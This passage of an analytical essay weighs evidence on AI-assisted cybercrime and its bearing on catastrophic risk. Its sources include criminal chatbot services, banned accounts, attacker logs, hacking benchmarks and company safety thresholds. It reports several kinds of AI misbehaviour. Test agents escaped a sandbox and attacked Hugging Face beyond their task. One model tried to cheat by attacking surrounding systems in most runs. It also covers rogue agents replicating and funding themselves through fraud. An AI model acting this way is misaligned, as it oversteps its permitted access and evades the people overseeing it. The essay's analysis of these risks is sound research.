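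This market is a poor test of whether fine-tuning works, since hardly anyone seems to have sold a fine-tuned model. It does show that sellers could make money without one. Buyers cannot inspect the model behind a chatbot, so a seller who pays for training competes with one who only writes a page of instructions. A repackaged product also improves whenever its seller switches to a better model. A gang that fine-tuned a model for its own attacks would have no reason to advertise it and would not appear in this research.

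### What the criminal services could do

In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University directly tested malicious services built on language models. They found 212 such services in 2023, of which 14 were commercial products advertised on underground markets and 198 were free projects on two public sites for building chatbots. The commercial products cost between $5 and $199, compared with $399 for a conventional piece of malware.

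Some of the sellers cheated their customers. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised access by email, but never received access. They also traced 84 payments to WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses over about eight weeks, totalling $28,325. That is less than half the median ransom payment in 2025, and some of it may have come from other buyers who received nothing.

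The researchers sent 31 requests for malicious programs, phishing emails or fake websites to the services they could use, and repeated each request to the commercial services three times. They checked whether answers had the right format, whether programs would compile (convert into a form a computer can run), whether websites worked in a browser and whether emails were easy to read. The strictest measure, evasiveness, counted only answers that passed these checks and got past a malware scanner or spam filter. According to a summary by DeepLearning.AI, *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, at least one service scored 67% or more on evasiveness for each type of request, but most scored below 30%.

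Even a high score may mean little, because a program that does nothing harmful will also get past a scanner. The researchers therefore tried some of the generated programs on software with known flaws. None of the 22 programs they ran against a call-centre system worked. Seven of the 39 they ran against a training website attacked it successfully, but not through the flaws the researchers had specified.

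These results support the view of forum members who found criminal chatbots disappointing, but only for 2023 models. A service that repackages a 2026 model would probably do much better, but its buyers would still pay extra for something they could get elsewhere.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's records show what people did with a model rather than what they said about it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

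Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. About two-thirds used Claude to write malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The extortion and theft cases Anthropic published are therefore a small part of the misuse it found, at least until March 2026.

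Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear criminal intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and through what kind of software |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences |

Guru and colleagues added the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact because they wanted to notice dangerous use before anyone was hurt. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. For example, someone with clear intent who builds working malware but has no known victim might get 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact. These add up to 50, but multiplying them would give zero. The score therefore measures how worrying an account looks, not whether its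 attacks succeeded or made money.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose about 1.7-fold, from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. These figures include medium-risk accounts and are shares of a selected group, so they don't show that the number of high-risk criminals rose 1.7-fold. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The cut-off between low and medium risk could also exaggerate it. If most accounts scored close to the cut-off, a gain of a few points each would move many of them across.

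Their figures on what people asked for changed less. Requests that involved finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. This fits a gradual move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but not a sudden change in who was attacking.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that skill is no longer a good indicator of how dangerous an attacker is. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20. But these numbers measure what people used Claude for, not whether they succeeded, so a beginner who asked for help with 16 techniques could have failed at all of them.

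### Logs that attackers left behind

Cisco Talos analysed attackers' prompt logs in August 2026 and concluded that skill largely determined what an attacker could achieve with AI. Experienced attackers built elaborate systems, while beginners produced tools that worked to some extent but that they could not repair or improve.

One beginner used a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send it. The model's replies then began to include objections, and the attacker had to keep arguing against them to get problems fixed. Another person, who knew the bulk-email business but not programming, used a model to build a mailing system for tens of millions of addresses. The system failed Google's check on the sender's identity throughout the period the logs cover, so Gmail began limiting the messages. Much of the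 model's work was fixing problems that its earlier changes had caused.

More capable users got further. A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. It collected data from 54 of the 9,180 targets on its list, or 0.6%. A Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent that looked for weaknesses in apps on Telegram and copied one app's database of more than 1,300 users. Hephaestus, a set of more than a dozen specialised agents, broke into several targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, without human help.

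The logs contain little about income. One attacker received payments from cryptocurrency mining on other people's computers, with as many as 582 machines connected at once. That attacker used AI for server maintenance and programming, but Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly linked this use to the mining software.

Talos found that most attackers got past models' safeguards without sophisticated methods, whereas the forum researchers found members complaining that jailbreaks kept failing. Both findings could be right, because many forum members wanted a chatbot that would answer anything, while Talos's attackers often presented their requests as ordinary security work. Talos may also have undercounted failures, since people who give up after a refusal leave shorter logs and may never put a server online for Talos to find.

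### Who is missing from each kind of evidence

| Evidence | Who appears | Who is probably missing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum study | People who discuss crime on open forums | Closed gangs, and anyone keeping a profitable method secret | To December 2025 |
| Indiana study | Sellers and builders who advertise or publish their chatbots | Gangs with private tools | 2023 |
| Anthropic's accounts | Claude users who were caught and left enough detail | Undetected users, and users of other models | March 2025 to March 2026 |
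| Talos logs | Attackers who exposed their own files | Careful attackers | Published August 2026 |

None of these sources can show what share of criminals use AI. Everyone in Anthropic's data used Claude, and Talos collected only AI logs, so neither dataset includes criminals who work without AI. The forum data does include such people, but members can boast about methods that don't work or keep quiet about those that do. Hughes and colleagues also note that many discussions on these forums have nothing to do with crime.

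These sources are probably biased in different directions. Open forums attract hobbyists and beginners, so they are likely to understate what professionals do. Anthropic's data misses attackers who use open models, but it may also make typical misuse look more serious than it is, because the company selected accounts it could describe in detail, and long operations probably leave more detail than a few questions do. Talos's logs include some people who appear to be legitimate security researchers.

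### Whether the sceptical findings still hold

The forum data ends nine months before the attacks that officials reported in autumn 2026. Hughes and colleagues had allowed that a major innovation might break through in 2026. In 2024, TrendAI predicted that disruptive AI attacks would probably not become widespread for another 12 to 24 months. That forecast was a little too early if the autumn campaigns mark the start.

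In December 2026, Positive Technologies was still finding ordinary models sold under criminal branding. The company also reviewed 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks and found only five in which a model acted with little or no human direction. Some of those were tests or lawful research.

The evidence on whether beginners gain little from AI is more mixed. Talos's logs suggest they do gain little, but the attacker in the OALABS case got into 14 companies. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described that attacker as a beginner, though they were probably not a complete novice.

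Other findings now look out of date. Forum members rejected open-weight models as slow and weak, but those models have since improved greatly, and attackers used DeepSeek's models in the autumn campaigns. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that could run a criminal operation, but by September 2026 criminals could download Cairn for free. In October, *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) described an infostealer that uses language models to profile its victims and rank their most valuable assets. Hughes and colleagues had found no serious malware of this kind for sale.

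Even if most criminals make little use of AI, a few heavy users could account for many of the attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten out of 1,000 criminals use agents to attack 1,200 targets each, roughly the scale of the campaign against online shops, and the other 990 attack five targets each by hand. A survey would show that only 1% of criminals used agents, but that 1% would make 12,000 of the 16,950 attacks, or about 71%.

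## From test scores to expected losses

The ten heavy users in that example make most of the attacks, but they could still cause little of the damage if few attacks succeed or the victims have little to lose. A hacking test helps to estimate how often attacks succeed, but not how many attacks people make or how much victims have to lose. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) objected that many researchers presented high scores as direct evidence of risk.

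### What a test score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda divide risk in a standard way, into hazard, frequency and impact. The hazard is a specific way to misuse a model, such as searching code for flaws. Frequency is how often criminals would do it. It depends partly on how well the model works, which a test can estimate, and partly on whether criminals want to use it. They are more likely to if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences. Impact depends on who adopts the method, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

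Phishing shows how a capable model can make little difference. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a sudden fall in attacks after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If phishers depended that much on free domain names, writing emails was probably not what limited them. However, these counts would not show a shift to fewer, better-aimed messages, and they do not measure how much money victims lost.

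Phishing tests may also measure the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would not help these scammers. But they filter their victims this way because talking to people who never pay is expensive, and chatbots make those conversations cheaper.

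To try out the framework, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack, worded so that their purpose was not obvious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them, but only 33% to 55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the help sped up known techniques but did not greatly reduce costs or let a complete beginner carry out an attack.

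That judgement applied to chatbots in early 2025. It came with a warning that the risk would rise considerably if someone released open-source tools that automated the work after a break-in, and criminals now have Cairn. Attackers also need less skill than before. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with little or no security training struggled with hard capture-the-flag tasks in an earlier trial, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. With agents, people without any expertise can now solve all of those tasks.

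Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt. The autumn attacks support this objection, since agents did well in hacking tests before attackers used them against hundreds of companies, but such a warning does not measure the damage.

### How long a task a model can complete

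A score of 60% means little to someone who does not know the test. Time horizons are easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure for software engineering. Researchers give a model many tasks, record which ones it completes and fit a curve such as

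P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert takes, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of three hours for h and 1 for b, the model would complete 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 12-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less, so a horizon is hard to interpret without the required success rate.

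*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied the method to hacking and found that the best models completed six-minute tasks half the time, and that this task length was doubling about every five months. In 2026, Lyptus Research estimated it at about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder.

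The increase from six minutes to three hours is thirtyfold in less than a year, whereas either doubling time would produce roughly a threefold increase. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from how the two studies chose and timed their tasks. Peters took some of the human times from competitions, which record how long the fastest team needed. If the winners finished a task in six minutes that would take a typical expert an hour, it counts as a six-minute task. Peters agreed that this could help explain the low result.

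The token limit also affects the measured horizon. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, and raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures horizons at a stricter success rate of 80%, with 2.5 million tokens per task, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the same jump, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

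Such models are nearly too capable for time horizons to measure. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and without the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR is also finding it harder to measure the skills used in AI research.

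AISI has therefore built harder simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke through it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

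A horizon measures technical labour, so it leaves out whether a defender would interrupt the work and whether anyone would pay for the result. The attacker in the OALABS case had enough technical help to get into 14 companies but apparently could not turn the access into money. Peters wrote in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that horizons are meant to help policymakers understand progress, not to judge risk.

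### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and loss

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to get from test scores to dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. For each one, the researchers calculate

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × loss per success

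They do this for the baseline without AI and again for attackers with unrestricted access to a model of a given ability. The difference is the uplift in dollars.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is itself the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ransomware gang gets into a company in 10% of attempts, gains control of the network in half of those cases and locks the files in 40% of the cases where it has control. Its chance of success is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 2%.

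The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and five from BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked security experts to estimate each input if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a particular one. For example, an expert might say that a gang would get into 12% of companies with an AI that could solve only the easiest task, and 20% with one that could solve them all. The researchers can then use these answers to convert a new model's benchmark score into inputs.

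Estimating the inputs takes a lot of work. The scenario of a gang attacking small firms with ransomware has ten inputs, so each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then revised them. To combine the results, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. This produced a spread of possible losses.

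Human experts estimated only that scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In seven scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected loss. None of the four inputs accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

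The calculation also included a hypothetical AI that could solve all the chosen benchmark tasks, and its expected losses were significantly higher still. Mythos Preview has already reached that level on Cybench, where it solved every task Anthropic gave it. The Cybench half of the risk model therefore cannot distinguish Mythos Preview from anything stronger.

### More attacks or better attacks

All the numbers in this example are invented. One hundred gangs each attack 50 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $40,000.

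| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Successes | Failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 4,900 | $4 million |
| AI doubles the attempts | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 9,800 | $8 million |
| AI doubles the success rate | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 4,800 | $8 million |
| AI doubles both | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 9,600 | $16 million |

Doubling the number of attempts has the same effect on losses as doubling the success rate, but the two call for different defences. Doubling the attempts also produces 4,900 more failures, which give defenders more chances to recognise the gangs' tools and block their servers. It also helps to make each attempt more expensive, for example by closing the accounts the gangs use to reach a model.

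If the success rate doubles instead, defenders see no more attacks than before and slightly fewer failures, so they might not notice the change until victims report it. They then have to find out which step has become easier. If gangs get into 20% of companies instead of 10%, companies need to patch their software and control logins better. If gangs still get into 10% but lock the files in 80% of the networks they control, up from 40%, companies would do better to separate their backups from the rest of the network. Both changes raise the overall success rate from 2% to 4%.

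### Why the estimates differ so much

Loss per success is often the hardest input to find. The records of the autumn campaign against online shops do not show what the victims lost. Even for ransomware, which researchers have followed for years, Chainalysis's worldwide total for 2025 is about 25 times the FBI's, and neither includes most of the damage to victims' businesses. Rare, very large losses make an average even harder to estimate. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the average loss exceeded at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, so a few extreme outcomes had a large effect on it.

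The inputs also affect one another. Suppose AI doubles the number of gangs in the example by bringing in 100 groups of beginners, who succeed in only 0.5% of their attempts. They would add 25 successful attacks and $1 million in losses, bringing the total to $5 million. Doubling the number of actors without adjusting the success rate would give $8 million. A higher success rate makes each attempt more profitable, which encourages more attempts. Loss per success may also fall if attackers move on to smaller victims.

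SaferAI's method partly addresses this problem. The experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, and each simulated outcome uses a single expert's answers. But the model ties the number of attackers and the loss per attack to benchmark scores, not directly to each other.

Defenders will change their behaviour as well. RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out what AI does for defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders already have some advantages, such as being able to design and observe their own networks and prepare to recover from damage. If AI doubled the attempts in the example while better security halved the success rate, losses would stay at $4 million. Losses therefore depend on how quickly defenders respond, which varies between companies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers any organisation's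 risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. SaferAI's estimates date from 2025, and much of their baseline data is older.

Small disagreements between experts also multiply, so an expert whose estimates of all four inputs are twice another's will get an expected loss 16 times as large. For ransomware against small firms, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human experts were also not always consistent. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer regardless of how difficult the benchmark task was.

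The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published them partly so that experts could see which inputs they disagree about. The human experts disagreed much less about the chance that a step would succeed than about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, which no hacking test measures.

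## How AI-assisted crime bears on catastrophic and existential risk

An expected loss of $10 billion a year could come from a million thefts of $10,000 each, or from a 2% annual chance of one disaster that costs $500 billion. SaferAI's formula gives the same result for both, but a country can withstand the thefts and might take decades to recover from the disaster.

Four main arguments link profitable crime to catastrophic and existential risk. The abilities that criminals use could also be used to shut down infrastructure. Criminal income could pay for AI systems that run without an owner. Already public models could become more dangerous as people learn to use them better. Finally, governments could take visible crime as a warning of more serious threats, or it could distract them from those threats.

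### Crime, catastrophe and extinction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is a reasonable working definition of a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a loss of humanity's prospects from which the survivors could never recover.

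Crime may already have passed OpenAI's dollar figure. Fortune cited estimates that scams cost more than $500 billion a year once unreported cases are included. Few people would call this a catastrophe, because the losses are spread over a year and across millions of victims, most of whom carry on with their lives. OpenAI excludes such cases by also requiring that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

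The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy more than $2.5 billion, so 80 attacks like it would cost over $200 billion. If they all happened in a single week rather than over 20 years, they could bankrupt suppliers, overwhelm the firms that repair networks and leave people without goods they need.

Financial losses don't add up to extinction, however large they are, so an argument that leads from crime to extinction needs a further event that kills people or permanently takes control away from them. This step is easy to miss when people describe AI risks as a matter of degree. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) puts phishing and human extinction on one spectrum of worries that differ mainly in how capable a model they assume. That gives people with different worries a good reason to listen to each other, but making a model ten times better at phishing only increases the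 amount of money stolen. The mechanisms Carlini gives for the extinction end of the spectrum, such as an individual making a biological weapon with a model's help, don't depend on phishing.

### Where the companies set their thresholds

The table compares three published policies on severe risks: OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version).

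| Company | Harm the policy covers | Threshold for hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | High: the model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: it does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
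| Anthropic | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | None |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm | The minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through cyberattacks if it had no safeguards |

The autumn campaigns nearly fit OpenAI's description of its High level, although many of the victims were poorly protected. OpenAI's reason for setting the level also concerns crime, because a model that reached it could upset the balance between attack and defence by greatly increasing the number of ordinary attacks. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

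On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of its 2025 framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI, which sells the model, paused some of the work, strengthened its protections and itself judged them good enough for release 25 days after the first announcement.

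Anthropic has documented more AI-assisted crime than almost anyone, but the table of thresholds in its policy covers only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. It still withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. According to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, Anthropic stated that this decision was not based on the policy's requirements. Anthropic can therefore be stricter than its policy, but it could also decide differently next time.

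Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. If they are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but every strong open-weight model makes the next release easier to justify, even as the total danger grows. Anthropic also allows such arguments, but its board and an independent trust must approve them when they play a major part in a decision. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed several of the April changes but found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

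All these thresholds depend on tests, and test results from before a release do not reliably predict the risk afterwards, a problem the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evaluation gap". In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and called for a response from the whole of society, according to *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). By September, about when the alliance had predicted, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained specifically to find software flaws.

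### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Some people in AI safety insist on distinguishing the two because they require different safeguards. A perfectly obedient model would still obey an extortionist, and a filter that blocks extortionists wouldn't stop a model from breaking into a system while working for an honest user.

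In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of software flaws, in an environment without internet access and with weakened safeguards. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how the agents found a way online, concluded that Hugging Face would have the solutions and attacked it. According to METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in a week, and around 700 took part in the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or made any money from it.

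OpenAI now measures the risk from malicious users separately from the risk of unauthorised actions by the model. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra did better on both measures, so work on one problem need not come at the expense of the other.

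Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment. If someone tells an agent to make as much money as it can without getting caught, and the agent decides to commit fraud, the person has misused the model but did not choose the crime. Training a model to refuse harmful requests also blurs the distinction, because the model then deliberately disobeys some users. But a criminal can remove the refusals from an open-weight model so that it obeys harmful requests too. The argument for treating misuse and misalignment as separate problems is therefore strongest for open-weight models, which developers control least.

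### From break-ins to failed infrastructure

An AI agent that can break into shops' computer networks could cause a catastrophe only if it can also break into those of power companies or hospitals, and somebody wants to do serious damage there. The damage would also have to hit many places at once and last long enough for people to die or an economy to fail.

The first of these premises has good support. The 2025 extortionist who used Claude Code attacked healthcare providers and emergency services. State-linked spies and the criminals who robbed online shops both used Cairn. OpenAI reasons that a model able to exploit flaws in all software could let one person cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. Astra is some way from having that ability. Irregular found that Astra could not break into any fully hardened target and was no better than its predecessor at evading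 detection.

The case that AI-assisted crime could lead to catastrophe is weakest on motive, because most profit-seeking criminals have good reasons to avoid causing one. An extortionist wants the victim to stay in business and pay, and a blackout that kills thousands of people would bring a far bigger police response than a stolen customer list. Criminals could still cause a catastrophe by accident, just as an agent's clean-up routine destroyed a company's data in one of the autumn break-ins. They could also sell access to someone with worse intentions, since a broker may not know what a buyer plans to do with it.

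Small losses become a large one when many places fail at once, a premise that arguments about AI and crime often leave out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 hospitals and each has a 1% chance of being shut by an attack in any given week. If the attacks are independent, an average of one hospital closes each week, and the chance that ten or more close together is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that all 100 run on software from one supplier, and that an attack on the supplier has a 1% chance each week of shutting them all. The average is still one hospital a week, but there is now a 1% chance that every hospital closes. More attacks on separate hospitals would raise the average without making it much more likely that all of them close at once.

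Shared suppliers are common, and criminals already exploit them. The ShinyHunters affiliate reached data from about 200 companies through one provider. But the affiliate only copied data and left the companies running, and in no public case have AI agents shut down essential services on a large scale. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that agents "could bring institutions that people rely on to a halt". The evidence supports treating such a catastrophe as a real possibility.

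The evidence on AI-assisted crime gives much less support to concerns about an existential catastrophe. A long blackout could kill many people, but other countries would still have power and could help. In one scenario Tuquero put to experts, AI agents in American military systems launch nuclear strikes on their own, which could kill far more people. But that scenario depends on armed forces giving agents control of weapons, which has little to do with how well agents can rob online shops.

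### Whether an AI system could live on stolen money

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR asked whether AI agents could copy themselves, fund themselves and run outside human control. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, such agents could earn significant revenue by taking a share of existing scam markets, and could get large numbers of AI chips through illegitimate channels. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of them.

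Victims of business email compromise reported $3.05 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. If rogue agents took 5% of that (an invented share), they would have about $152 million a year. That would rent almost 3,900 H100 chips around the clock at roughly $4.50 an hour each, the price Wei and colleagues paid for their experiment. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 18 of these chips, so the agents could run roughly 215 copies.

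Running a single copy would cost about $710,000 a year. At the average reported loss of $123,000, six successful frauds would pay for it, and one fraud every three years would cover a small model that fits on one chip. Running costs are therefore not a major obstacle. But these figures assume that the agents keep everything they steal. Banks reverse transfers, money mules take a share and criminals cheat one another, and an agent without human partners might find these problems harder to handle than a gang does.

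The threat also requires a model that runs unsupervised and acts to keep itself running, either because of its own tendencies or because someone told it to. Anyone can now run a model unsupervised by downloading one with open weights. A model escaping from its developer's computers is also more plausible than in 2024. METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*.

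Surviving for long would be harder for an agent. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that can rebuild complex programs, which would take a person weeks. The same agents did significantly worse on tasks requiring strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to hide from the police for years. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so they never had to pay for anything. No public case shows an AI system supporting itself through crime. In a variant of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, self-replicating systems spread from mid-2026, but nobody seems to have reported this by December.

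Even if agents could support themselves, it is unclear why that would be a catastrophe. Ransomware gangs took in about $820 million in 2025, over five times the income in the example above, without causing one. Money would make a rogue system more dangerous than a rich gang only if the system could buy something that gangs can't, such as rapid improvements to its own capabilities. With a few thousand rented chips, it would be far behind the leading developers in making such improvements, unless it found a much more efficient method.

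METR gave low priority to a specific threshold for rogue replication and focused on measuring general autonomy and adaptability. Anthropic likewise changed its replication threshold in October 2024 so that reaching it would only prompt further testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had first described called for stronger safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI has classed replication as a research topic, outside the categories that trigger safeguards. These decisions were reasonable when agents could barely finish an afternoon's work. Agents have since escaped from a test environment and organised an attack together, so the companies have good reason to reconsider.

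The forum researchers would probably disagree. Many existential scenarios have an AI system break out of its confinement, connect to the internet and seize computers, money and physical infrastructure. In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues called these scenarios "effectively science fiction" and saw little sign that current models were heading that way. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke out, connected to the internet and compromised another company. The phrase no longer fits those first steps, but nothing in the incident came close to control over infrastructure, so it still fits the later ones. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, had already objected to using the phrase as an argument, since today's models would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, also disagrees with most predictions of extinction but thinks people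 should answer them with reasons.

### Models that become more dangerous after release

If people have not yet learned to get the most out of existing models, the danger can grow without new models. Small changes after training can raise hacking scores considerably, and longer runs now help more than they used to. A developer's safety test therefore measures only what people could do with the model at the time of the test.

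Anthropic's early policy tried to allow for this with a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in the scale of the model. Davidson and colleagues measured improvements in the same kind of unit and found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. A fivefold gain would shrink the buffer from 6 to 1.2. Two techniques worth a factor of three each would use it up if their effects multiplied, although Davidson and colleagues expected each new technique to add less than the last. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it could not predict such gains with confidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk was low that these tests had seriously understated its models' capabilities.

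Current policies deal with part of the problem. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its public models, but the report does not have to cover hacking. Google DeepMind tests models with scaffolding and extra computing time, and considers a new assessment when a later version is materially more capable. It concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its own testers do. If an outsider publishes a better agent program, the model has not changed, so the company would have to notice the effect through its monitoring.

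The attackers who used Cairn in the autumn got their reach from a free program and from models that other people had trained. Stronger models came out during the same months, so nobody can say how much of the increase in attacks came from the program.

The main objection is that old models can improve only so much, and new models advance capability faster. Fine-tuning on competition write-ups improved a model far less than Moonshot improved its own model between two releases, although the tests were different. A developer can also retest a closed model and tighten its safeguards at any time. An outdated test therefore matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't withdraw a release. There is good evidence that a public model can become more useful to thieves after its release. No experiment has shown that cheap changes can take a model from ordinary break-ins to potentially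 catastrophic attacks, but a model already close to that level would need only a small improvement.

### Warning or distraction

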